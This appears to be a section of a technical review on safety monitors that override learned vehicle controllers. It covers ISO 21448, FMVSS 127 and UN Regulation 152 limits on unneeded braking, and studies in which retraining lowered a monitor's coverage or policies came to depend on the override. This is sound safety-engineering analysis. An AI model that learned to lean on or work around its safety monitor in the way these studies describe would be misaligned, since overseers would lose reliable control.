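The standard describes in steps how a hazard arises. The first is a functional insufficiency, such as a radar that cannot measure how high an object stands above the road. The insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, such as a steel plate lying in its lane. The car then brakes hard, and a collision follows only if someone is driving close behind and cannot stop.

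Engineers look for triggering conditions through analysis and testing. Once they find one, they can improve the sensors, limit how hard the car brakes for flat objects, or exclude roadworks from the operational design domain. They can't write tests for triggers they don't know about, so ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to argue that the remaining unknown hazards are acceptably rare and to keep watching for new ones after the car goes on sale.

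### Deriving a target for unneeded braking

The argument depends on an acceptance criterion, which is the amount of risk that is tolerable, such as a maximum number of injuries per hour of driving. It also depends on a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that the system meets the criterion, such as a number of test hours without unneeded hard braking.

An annex to ISO 21448 links harm to behaviour with a product of probabilities:

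$$A = R \cdot P_E \cdot P_C \cdot P_S$$

$A$ is the acceptable rate of harm, and $R$ is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, here unneeded hard braking. $P_E$ is the probability that the braking happens where it could hurt someone. $P_C$ is the probability that the people involved then cannot avoid a collision, and $P_S$ is the probability that the collision causes that harm. Once the manufacturer has chosen $A$ and estimated the three probabilities, the formula gives the highest acceptable $R$.

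For example, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles injured 574,000 people in the United States in 2019, according to NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so this is about one injury every 8.4 million km, or every 117,000 hours at 72 km/h. Suppose a manufacturer lets its monitor's unneeded braking add at most 1% to that risk. The 1% limit and the other values below are invented, except for the number of injuries per collision, which comes from the same crash figures.

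| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Acceptable rate of injuries, $A$ | 1 in 11.7 million hours |
| A vehicle is following closely, $P_E$ | 10% |
| Its driver cannot avoid a collision, $P_C$ | 10% |
| Injuries per collision, $P_S$ | 0.26 |
| **Highest acceptable rate of unneeded hard braking, $R$** | **1 in 30,000 hours** |
| **Test hours without an event (95% confidence)** | **about 91,000** |

The last row uses the rule of three. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need about three months to complete the test. If the example monitor that intervenes unnecessarily every 28 hours braked hard each time, its rate would be about 1,100 times the limit.

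The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In dense traffic, a vehicle might be close behind in half of the braking events, and half of those vehicles' drivers might be unable to stop. The limit would then be one event in about 760,000 hours. If the backup controller only slowed the car briefly, so that one close follower in 1,000 collided with it, the limit would be one event in about 300 hours.

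ISO 21448 leaves all these values to the manufacturer. It describes several principles for choosing a criterion, such as requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, but does not impose one. The manufacturer also decides how hard the car must brake for an event to count, and how to divide the test hours among simulation, test tracks and public roads. Two companies could both follow the standard and set limits that differ by a factor of 1,000. A claim of compliance therefore means little without the criterion and the assumptions behind it.

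### Standards for learned components

Several newer documents on machine learning discuss monitors as a way to control its risks, but none sets a maximum rate of unneeded interventions.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two main road-vehicle safety standards to components that use artificial intelligence. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a document it issues before a full standard exists. It covers training data, testing, the safety argument and the observation of a system in use. It treats monitoring and redundancy as architectural measures that can compensate for a learned component's errors. Manufacturers have to derive the limits on those errors from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, so a limit on unneeded braking has to come from a calculation like the one above.

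UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and its third edition dates from 2023. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics that the case must either cover or justify omitting. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the case's assumptions still hold in use. The rate of unnecessary hard braking would be a natural indicator. But the company chooses the indicators and their thresholds, and an assessor checks whether the safety case's argument is sound.

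ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, covers artificial intelligence and functional safety in all industries. It classifies each use by how much influence the learned component has on a safety function. A learned policy separated from an independent conventional monitor would fall into one of the less demanding categories, while a monitor that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians would fall into the most demanding one. The report also describes using a supervising function to keep a learned component within safe limits. One category covers learned components that affect a safety function only indirectly, for example by increasing how often it has to act, much as a bolder driving policy causes more overrides.

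As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in 2025 and is meant to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Because it builds on the general functional safety standards, it shares their focus on dangerous failures, and a target rate for unneeded interventions would again have to come from the application.

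### Guidance for aircraft

The aircraft standard ASTM F3269 describes a safety monitor that limits the behaviour of a function too complex to verify by ordinary means. It sets no general limit on how often the monitor may switch away from that function without need, so an applicant has to agree a limit with the aviation authority. ASTM International, an American standards body, first published the standard in 2017 for drones and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. The roles it defines for the complex function, safety monitor, switch and recovery functions correspond to the parts of the Simplex architecture.

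Official guidance on learned components is less settled. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe European and US documents as agreeing that an independently designed monitor should check a learned component, but note that the documents don't form a single certification regime. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance is a concept paper, the FAA's 2024 document is a roadmap, and the joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE is still in development. Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that builds systems of this kind, so they have an interest in finding agreement. Even if the documents agree on the need for a monitor, neither the European concept paper nor the FAA roadmap specifies how often it may intervene wrongly.

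### The two US false-activation tests

The US rule for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, sets a numerical limit on braking force. It applies to cars and other light vehicles of up to 4,536 kg. Section S5.3 of eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a continuously updated online copy of the regulation, requires automatic braking to add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration that manual braking would produce. The limit applies only in the two situations described in section S9.

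In the first test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel trench plate like the one in the Freightliner test. The plate is 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick, and lies flat in the middle of the car's path, with its long side parallel to the direction of travel. In the second, the car drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars, with 4.5 m between their nearest front wheels.

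The procedure is the same for both and depends on how long the car would take to reach the plate or the dummies at its test speed.

| Time to reach the object | Distance at 80 km/h | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 111 m | Begins holding the speed within 1.6 km/h and the path within 0.3 m |
| 2.1 s | 47 m | Releases the accelerator (only in runs with manual braking) |
| 1.1 s | 24 m | Presses the brake hard enough for 0.4 g (only in runs with manual braking) |

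If the car gives a collision warning, the tester releases the accelerator within half a second. In runs without manual braking, the car fails if its own braking reaches 0.25 g. In runs with manual braking, it fails if it adds 0.25 g to the tester's 0.4 g, which catches systems that wrongly turn a driver's mild braking into an emergency stop.

The run ends when the car passes the object or stops before it, and stopping is not in itself a failure. A car that warned the tester at the five-second point and braked at a steady 0.24 g would stop after about 105 m, just short of the plate, and still meet the limit. Peak deceleration is a reasonable measure of how suddenly a following driver has to react, but it does not measure the danger of a car stopped in a traffic lane.

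Consumer Reports wanted the limit to be zero because braking at 0.25 g is noticeable to passengers and could confuse the driver. NHTSA kept the limit at 0.25 g because very light braking is hard to separate from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and because it thought such small decelerations were unlikely to lead to a crash.

### Why passing the tests does not establish a rate

The two tests, each run with and without manual braking, make four combinations. Even if these were four random samples of real driving, a car that passed one run of each would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure probability above 53% per encounter. NHTSA can repeat runs and expects a car to pass all of them, but ruling out a probability above 1% would take about 300 independent passes.

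Converting a probability per encounter into a rate also requires knowing how often encounters occur. If a car encounters a steel plate every 30 hours and brakes hard for one plate in 100, it brakes unnecessarily once every 3,000 hours. That rate is ten times the limit in the ISO 21448 example, and it excludes unnecessary braking for shadows, signs or parked cars on bends.

The test conditions in FMVSS 127 also exclude many likely triggers of wrong interventions on ordinary roads. Testers drive in daylight on a smooth, dry surface, with clean sensors, no rain or fog, and no low sun ahead. The car may not pass under a bridge, overhead sign or gantry, although overhead structures caused many of the false alerts in the Virginia Tech truck study. These conditions make the tests repeatable.

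The Automotive Safety Council (ASC in the rule), a suppliers' association, warned that engineers could program a vehicle to pass any specific false-activation test. A monitor with a learned detector could become tuned to a test without anyone intending it. If the training data include many photographs of steel plates on test tracks, the detector may learn to ignore those plates while still reacting to a metal bridge joint.

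NHTSA does not claim otherwise. It describes the tests as a baseline that is "by no means comprehensive" and cannot eliminate false activations.

### Why the regulator kept them

NHTSA's main concern was that unneeded hard braking could cause rear-end crashes. It chose the steel plate test because such plates had been a known problem for some sensors, and the gap test because city drivers often pass between parked vehicles. Several manufacturers and suppliers objected that modern sensors no longer had these weaknesses and that two scenarios could not represent real traffic. NHTSA replied that it was impossible to test every circumstance, but that these tests would at least stop old problems from returning in new designs.

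NHTSA also relies on its authority over safety defects. A vehicle that passes both tests may still have a defect if it brakes unnecessarily too often, and the agency can then investigate it and seek a recall, as in the Freightliner and Honda cases. But the rule doesn't define how often is too often, so manufacturers learn the limit only when the agency acts, after the vehicles are on the road.

NHTSA considered two alternatives that would have covered a wider range of triggers. The first would have required manufacturers to keep documents showing that they had followed process standards, including ISO 21448, to suppress false braking. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported this because they thought false braking was best prevented during development. The carmaker FCA objected that a vehicle standard should judge the finished car by objective criteria, and Mitsubishi argued that nobody could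 predict and document every false-positive scenario. NHTSA kept the track tests, though it considered such documents useful and noted that it could request them in an investigation.

The second alternative was to make cars store data about significant automatic braking, such as any that reduced speed by more than 20 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board supported data storage because investigators would otherwise struggle to tell whether a system had acted in a crash. Bosch, another supplier, pointed out that recorded data cannot show whether the system's decision was reasonable. Volkswagen added that judging most activations would require camera images, which most current vehicles could not store.

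These are real difficulties, and they make any override hard to label. Still, stored events combined with the distance driven would have given at least an upper limit on the rate of unneeded braking, which neither the documents nor the track tests can provide. NHTSA left data storage for a possible later rule.

### Whether stricter braking rules cause more false braking

Manufacturers object most strongly to the other half of FMVSS 127. From September 2029, a car must avoid hitting a stationary car at any test speed from 10 to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. Porsche and Volkswagen warned that this could lead to more premature or unnecessary braking, because the rule requires full avoidance at about twice the relative speed that the UN rule does.

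The arithmetic supports part of their argument. To avoid hitting a stationary object, a car that approaches at speed $v$ and can brake at $a$ has to begin full braking at least $v/(2a)$ seconds before it would otherwise reach the object. At 8 m/s², this is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h. The system therefore has to decide twice as early at 80 km/h as at 40 km/h, when the object is further away and the driver is more likely to brake or steer around it without help.

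The moment of braking also varies between runs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, pointed to NHTSA's own tests of three vehicles, in which the variation was at least 0.15 seconds, enough time for a car at 80 km/h to travel 3.3 m. Since the rule allows no contact in any run, a careful manufacturer will probably make the system brake earlier than it needs to on average.

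In its reply to the petitions, NHTSA (2024) refused to allow contact at up to 10 km/h or to pass a car that succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. It argued that the requirement was achievable. One car it tested had met the requirements, although it was not designed for them and cost less than the market average. The Alliance objected that even this car had not avoided contact in every run of the hardest test. NHTSA also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year.

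These results show that systems are getting better at avoiding collisions, but they don't settle the objection about false braking, because a car can improve its results either by recognising hazards better or by braking on weaker evidence. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the same cars' unneeded braking on public roads before and after the change. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. A modest increase in mild unneeded braking would probably not outweigh that benefit, but a large increase in unneeded full stops might.

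FMVSS 127 also bars manufacturers from giving drivers a control that switches off automatic emergency braking, with a few exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. NHTSA rejected requests to allow one. The ban prevents drivers from losing protection because of a few annoying alarms, but it also means they must put up with however often the system intervenes unnecessarily.

### The proposal of November 2026

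On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers and companies that complete or alter vehicles would have until September 2032. The agency announced this in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, it is a notice of proposed rulemaking, and the 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency issues a final rule.

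The stated reason is that the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, and therefore unable to sell them, according to the notice quoted in *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking magazine Land Line.

In the proposal, NHTSA also asks for comments and performance data on false-positive braking and on the safety risks of unexpected braking. Comments are due within 60 days of the notice's publication in the Federal Register. When the agency adopted the 2024 rule, it had no measured rate of unneeded braking for the systems the rule would require. The announcement mentions clearer tolerances for test speeds and a procedure for checking that systems detect malfunctions, but no new false-activation test.

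The data may be hard to interpret because manufacturers hold most of it and many of them oppose the rule. The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal court in January 2025, and according to the National Law Review, the court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule. Just Auto's *New US emergency braking rule practically impossible* reports that the Alliance had earlier called the requirement to stop from 62 mph "practically impossible with available technology". After the proposal, its head, John Bozzella, said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. Manufacturers could support this prediction about future systems by publishing the number of unneeded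 braking events per kilometre at different settings, along with the collisions each setting avoids.

Safety groups oppose the extension. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it an unnecessary delay that endangers road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found the delay especially confusing because the government is also trying to speed up the introduction of self-driving cars, which use automatic braking too.

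FMVSS 127 fits those cars poorly. Its limit on false activations compares automatic braking with manual braking, which a car without a brake pedal doesn't have. When companies raised similar problems with the standard's malfunction warnings, NHTSA said it would cover automated vehicles in separate rules. The false-activation tests also measure only the car's overall braking, so they cannot show whether the learned policy or the monitor caused the braking.

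### UN Regulation 152

Many countries outside the United States use UN Regulation 152 for emergency braking in cars and light vans. It sets a general design requirement, whereas FMVSS 127 sets a limit on deceleration. The version adopted by UNECE (2021), the UN body that maintains the regulation, requires the system to minimise collision warnings and avoid emergency braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision. The manufacturer must demonstrate this in an assessment of the system's electronics that includes a list of false-reaction scenarios.

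| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the car | The manufacturer certifies it, and NHTSA may test it later | An approval authority, before sale |
| Full avoidance of a stationary car without driver braking | Up to 80 km/h | Up to 40 km/h; slower impacts allowed at higher test speeds |
| Rule on false braking | Less than 0.25 g of added deceleration in two tests | Duty to avoid it, with an assessment that includes listed scenarios |
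| Scenarios | Steel plate; gap between stationary cars | Include curved roads, turning and stationary vehicles beside the car's path |
| Maximum rate of unneeded braking | None | None |

The UN scenarios usefully include curved roads and turns. On a bend, a parked car or guardrail can be straight ahead even though the road leads away from it, and a monitor that assumes the car will keep going straight will brake. Porsche asked NHTSA to adopt these scenarios, and the agency agreed that they were relevant but kept its own two tests.

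According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, Japan objected that the regulation's drafters had taken the UN scenarios from the rule for heavy vehicles on highways without checking whether they suited cars in cities. Japan also questioned the requirement that the system give no warning at all where there is no imminent risk. The UN later revised the list of scenarios, and the change took effect on 30 September 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. India's standard for the same type of vehicle, AISC's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System* (2026), refers to Regulation 152 and has its own appendix of false-reaction scenarios.

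The assessment covers the manufacturer's design work as well as the listed scenarios, so an approval authority can ask how the system handles triggers that are not on the list. This makes the assessment closer to ISO 21448 than a track test is. It also depends more on the assessor's judgement, so two authorities could accept quite different nuisance rates.

The introduction to the regulation comes closest to defining a tolerable level of wrong interventions. According to UNECE, the system should not give so many false warnings or brake falsely so often in real-world conditions that drivers are encouraged to switch it off. This is a sensible test for a car with a driver, but it measures annoyance more than danger. A driver might tolerate one hard stop a year, even though that stop could cause a crash. The test has no direct equivalent for a monitor that overrides a learned policy, because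 the policy cannot be annoyed.

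## Where hazard analysis fails for learned components

Standards and vehicle rules leave the maximum rate of unneeded interventions to the manufacturer, which must derive one by analysing how its system could cause harm. Engineers developed the usual methods for machines whose behaviour was specified in advance. A learned controller can break all six assumptions behind these methods: that a specification defines what a malfunction is, that engineers can list the ways parts fail, that demands on the monitor arrive at a stable rate, that controller and monitor fail independently, that the backup action is safe, and that the controller does not change in response to the monitor.

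### Three methods

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) starts from the whole vehicle. Engineers list its functions, such as braking, and ask what would happen if each one were missing, too strong or active at the wrong time. They combine each malfunction with a driving situation, then rate the risk and set safety goals as ISO 26262 describes.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace the effect of each failure on the system, and decide how to prevent or detect it. The radar in the example car can stop sending data, freeze on its last reading, or report an object that isn't there. The first two failures could make the monitor miss a lorry, and the third could make it brake on an empty road.

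Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control rather than a chain of component failures. The method's handbook, as summarised in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), assumes that components can cause accidents by interacting unsafely even when none has failed. Engineers first define the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between components. Third, they identify control actions that could be unsafe, and fourth, they work out how each one might come about. *RL-STPA* (2026) counts writing safety requirements as a fifth step.

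The handbook gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the monitor's command to brake fully.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The monitor does not give it | The car hits a stationary lorry |
| The monitor gives it and causes a hazard | The car brakes for a shadow with a van close behind |
| The monitor gives it too early, too late or out of order | The car starts braking 15 m from the lorry |
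| The monitor stops too soon or continues too long | The car stays stopped in the lane after the alarm has cleared |

STPA therefore covers nuisance interventions whether or not a part has failed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with learned components, gives a similar example of an unsafe control action, in which a check on a program's output suppresses correct answers.

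### Malfunctions without a specification

A malfunction is a departure from intended behaviour, so HARA and FMEA both need a statement of what the designers intended. Nobody has written a detailed enough one for the example car's policy. Its makers trained it on data and never specified how far from a parked lorry it should begin to steer. Terrosi and colleagues argue that this lack of an explicit design undermines the established way of verifying critical systems, which is to check the product against its specification.

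If the policy passes a lorry with half a metre to spare, no document specifies whether that is a malfunction. Engineers can add a rule requiring a one-metre gap, but it covers only that case, and writing a complete set of such rules would amount to writing the driving program by hand.

Even though the monitor has a specification, a hazard analysis that covers only malfunctions will miss some of its errors. When the monitor brakes for a parked lorry that the policy was about to steer around, it is following its rule exactly, so the analysis would not count the braking as a fault.

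Listing failure modes works for the computer that runs the policy, because memory chips and connectors fail in a limited number of ways. It works much less well for the learned function, because nobody can say in advance which of the many possible inputs the network will misread. Even for small images of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits.

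Engineers can group a network's errors into a short, useful list of outcomes, such as a missed object, an invented object or a wrong distance. But a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) also requires an estimate of how often each failure happens, and for a network that depends on the scenes it processes. The list also leaves out errors that are dangerous only in sequence. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and discarded her movement history each time, so an analysis of single wrong classifications could easily have missed the problem.

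### A backup that can cause harm

Shutting down a chemical plant usually ends the hazard, so engineers can treat that backup action as safe. They cannot assume the same of full braking on a road, which can cause a rear-end crash or leave the car on the tracks at a level crossing.

The monitor's designers could take the traffic behind into account, but in some states no braking force would avoid both a collision ahead and one from behind, and they would have to decide which to risk. A hazard analysis that records "car brakes to a standstill" as the safe outcome leaves out that decision.

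### How further training changed what a monitor caught

To estimate how often the car will crash with its monitor on, engineers would like to measure two quantities separately and multiply them:

$$\text{crashes per km} = \text{crashes per km without the monitor} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

Coverage is the share of the policy's potential crashes that the monitor prevents. Measuring coverage and the policy's crash rate separately takes much less testing than measuring the crash rate of the complete car. If coverage stayed the same after retraining, engineers could also reuse the old coverage figure and remeasure only the policy. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory", because coverage depends on the controller. With the monitor on, their simulated car crashed more often after further training than before it, and the results for each traffic setting show why.

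The car drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and one neural network did everything from perception to steering and braking. The monitor, a conventional program, compared two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast objects were approaching and braked when the remaining distance became too short.

The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios. Each scenario used one of 150 starting points, which had its own route through 15 randomly chosen places, one of four traffic levels, and one of four sets of random events. The normal traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

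Terrosi and colleagues measured coverage by replaying each recorded trip and letting the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash.

| Traffic | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Crashes per km, no monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
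| Twice the pedestrians | Crashes per km, no monitor | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| | Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.257 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | Crashes per km, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
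| Twice both | Crashes per km, no monitor | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| | Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.220 |

In every setting, the fifth version was the safest without the monitor but crashed more often than the second version with it. The contrast was greatest with twice as many vehicles, where the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second when both ran without the monitor and 18% more when both ran with it.

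Training removed many of the hazards that the monitor could handle and added a few that it could not. With twice the vehicles, the second version had about 0.52 potential crashes per kilometre that the monitor prevented and 0.17 that it did not, compared with 0.31 and 0.20 for the fifth version.

Coverage is an average over different kinds of demand:

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_i w_i\,c_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of demands of kind $i$, and $c_i$ is the share of those demands that the monitor catches. Retraining the policy changes the weights $w_i$ even if each $c_i$ stays the same.

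Suppose the example car's monitor catches 99% of demands in which the policy reacts late to a queue, but only 50% of those in which another vehicle cuts in closely. If eight in ten demands involve queues, coverage is 89%. Retraining then teaches the policy to brake for queues, which leaves one queue demand and the same two cut-ins. Coverage falls to 66%, although the car is slightly safer. If the new policy also drives closer to other lanes and causes a third cut-in, the car crashes about 40% more often than before retraining, even though there are fewer than half as many demands.

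Giving the monitor its own lidar protects it from a failure of the policy's sensors, but does not make it independent of the policy. For the hazard calculation, the two are independent only if the monitor performs as well in scenes where the policy fails as it does in all others. Some scenes are hard for both. For example, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van gives both very little time to react. Engineers therefore have to measure the monitor's coverage on the policy's own failures, because a high score on randomly chosen obstacles may not apply to those failures.

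Terrosi and colleagues followed only one network through its training, and its progress was uneven, with the third version crashing more than the second. They claim only that the effect can occur, and conclude that engineers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, that in most systems a person still chooses which update to adopt. That person's decision is a natural time to repeat the tests, and it would disappear if robots adopted their own updates.

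### Policies that depend on the override

In the CARLA experiment, the network trained without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether including the monitor's alerts in training would reduce coverage further. Other researchers have found that some policies come to rely on an override when they learn with it switched on.

Suppose the example car's policy learns by trial and error in a simulator, with the monitor active. The policy drives towards a queue without braking, the monitor stops the car, and the trip continues without a crash. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compares training set-ups. In the simplest one, the training record pairs the policy's unsafe command with the reward that followed the backup's safe command, so the policy can learn that not braking works well.

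Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents (policies that learn from reward) on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. In the docking tasks, the agent started 100–150 m from another craft and had to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The override enforced a speed limit that was about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and fell as the craft came closer.

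They trained each kind of agent ten times with different random seeds, then tested each agent 100 times with the override on and off. An agent depended on the override if it did much worse with the override off. The table gives success rates for one training algorithm, PPO, with an override that checked each command by simulating the backup controller.

| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success, override on | Success, override off |
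|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, agents depended strongly on the override, and penalising overrides reduced this dependence but didn't eliminate it. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did equally well without the override. Within an affected group, whether an agent depended on the override varied with the random seed. The researchers conclude that training with an override always carries a risk of dependence. A company can't rule out dependence from the training method alone, so it has to switch the monitor off in simulation and test the specific policy it intends to use.

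This result differs from that of Phan and colleagues, who also used a pendulum. After training on the backup's substituted actions, their networks proposed an unrecoverable command in every run. The task alone evidently does not determine whether a policy becomes dependent.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found an even larger drop in a simulated navigation task, in which a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained some policies with a safety filter, some with a penalty for commands the filter would change, and some with both, then tested them in 1,000 random environments.

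| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter alone did worse, once the filter was removed, than one that had never had a filter. Adding a penalty during training largely solved the problem. The penalty alone gave nearly the same result as the penalty and filter together, so it seems to account for most of the policy's ability to work without the filter. The tasks in both studies were far simpler than driving.

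Training without the monitor avoids this dependence but can cause frequent interventions later. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated four-legged robots competed to cross each other's line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Adding a safety filter to policies trained without one raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but the policies won barely more often. In some states they kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept intervening.

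In a version of the game with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter to a policy trained without it reduced the policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and barely changed its safety. A policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games. Wu and colleagues say such a policy learns to cooperate with the filter and avoid unnecessary overrides. They did not test it with the filter off, so their results do not show whether it had also become dependent on the filter. *FAITH* likewise reports that a policy performs worse if it has not trained through the filter.

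*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It proves that a policy trained without accounting for the filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints. As Wu and colleagues point out, the proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes only unsafe actions. Such a filter would make no nuisance interventions by the safe-set definition, but real monitors have to err on the side of intervening. The theorem also concerns performance with the filter on, so it does not rule out the policy's dependence on the filter.

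*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the override acted in 80.6% of steps. The pendulum controller learned its commands but not how long to wait between them.

A monitor's record can look better when the policy comes to depend on it. Earlier, the example monitor made 0.036 nuisance interventions an hour, and only 0.27% of its interventions were needed. Suppose that after retraining, the policy relies on the monitor to avoid hitting one queue in every ten hours of driving. These interventions are needed, so the share of needed interventions rises to about 73%. But the monitor still misses 1% of demands, so it now misses one every 1,000 hours instead of one every million. The nuisance rate stays the same, so a company that tracked only that rate would not notice the change.

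### What the replies repair

Safety researchers have responded by extending STPA to the training process, analysing triggering conditions instead of failure modes, and adding monitors that check the assumptions behind the analysis. In the table, "repairs" means the method no longer depends on the premise.

| Premise | STPA extended to training | Triggering conditions | Assumption monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
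| A specification defines a malfunction | Repairs | Repairs | Leaves |
| Engineers can list failure modes | In part | In part | In part |
| Demands arrive at a stable rate | Leaves | Leaves | In part |
| Controller and monitor fail independently | In part | In part | Leaves |
| The backup action is safe | Repairs | Repairs | In part |
| The controller does not adapt to the monitor | In part | Leaves | In part |

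Ordinary STPA does not require a specification of the policy, because analysts identify which commands could cause a loss. They also consider braking a possible cause of harm. *UniSTPA* (2025) identifies three weaknesses when engineers apply STPA to a car driven by a single learned system. The engineers treat the whole system as a black box, examine only the period after release, and have no way to account for problems specific to learning, such as biased data or a badly chosen training objective. UniSTPA therefore defines hazards for each stage of development and extends the control structure to cover data collection and training.

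*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had earlier surveyed such extensions and proposed a new one, DeepSTPA. DeepSTPA also follows the learned component through its development and models the network layer by layer to look for the root causes of errors. The paper compares it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system.

For the example car, an extended analysis would include the training program as a controller that acts on the policy. One of its unsafe actions would be to give full reward for a trip on which the monitor had to brake. Engineers could then foresee that the policy might learn to depend on the monitor, and add a penalty for such braking. They could also find causes that affect both the policy and the monitor. But STPA lists scenarios without their frequencies, so engineers can use it to foresee that coverage may fall after retraining,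 but not to estimate by how much. It also can't fully explain why a network might misread a scene, however finely engineers divide the network into layers.

Under ISO 21448, analysts list triggering conditions instead of failed parts. Triggering conditions are circumstances in which working parts behave dangerously. This approach can be combined with STPA. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a study of lane-keeping assistance that used STPA to find hazardous control actions and then evaluated the system's insufficiencies under various triggering conditions. For the example car, heavy spray would be an important triggering condition because it can mislead the policy and the monitor at the same time.

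The list of conditions that trigger interventions can never be shown to be complete, and parts of it are valid for only one policy. A parked lorry triggers no intervention if the policy moves over early. After retraining, the policy may move over later, and every parked lorry on the route will then trigger one.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses a simpler measure of how much the safety argument still rests on the learned policy. It calculates the share of critical hazards that have a barrier that does not rely on the policy to act, such as a mechanical limit or an independent safety filter. If 15 of 20 critical hazards have one, the share is 75%, and the other five need attention first. The measure does not show how well each barrier works. The lidar monitor in the CARLA experiment would count as a barrier for all five versions of the network, although its coverage in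 normal traffic fell from 76% to 57%.

### Monitors that check assumptions

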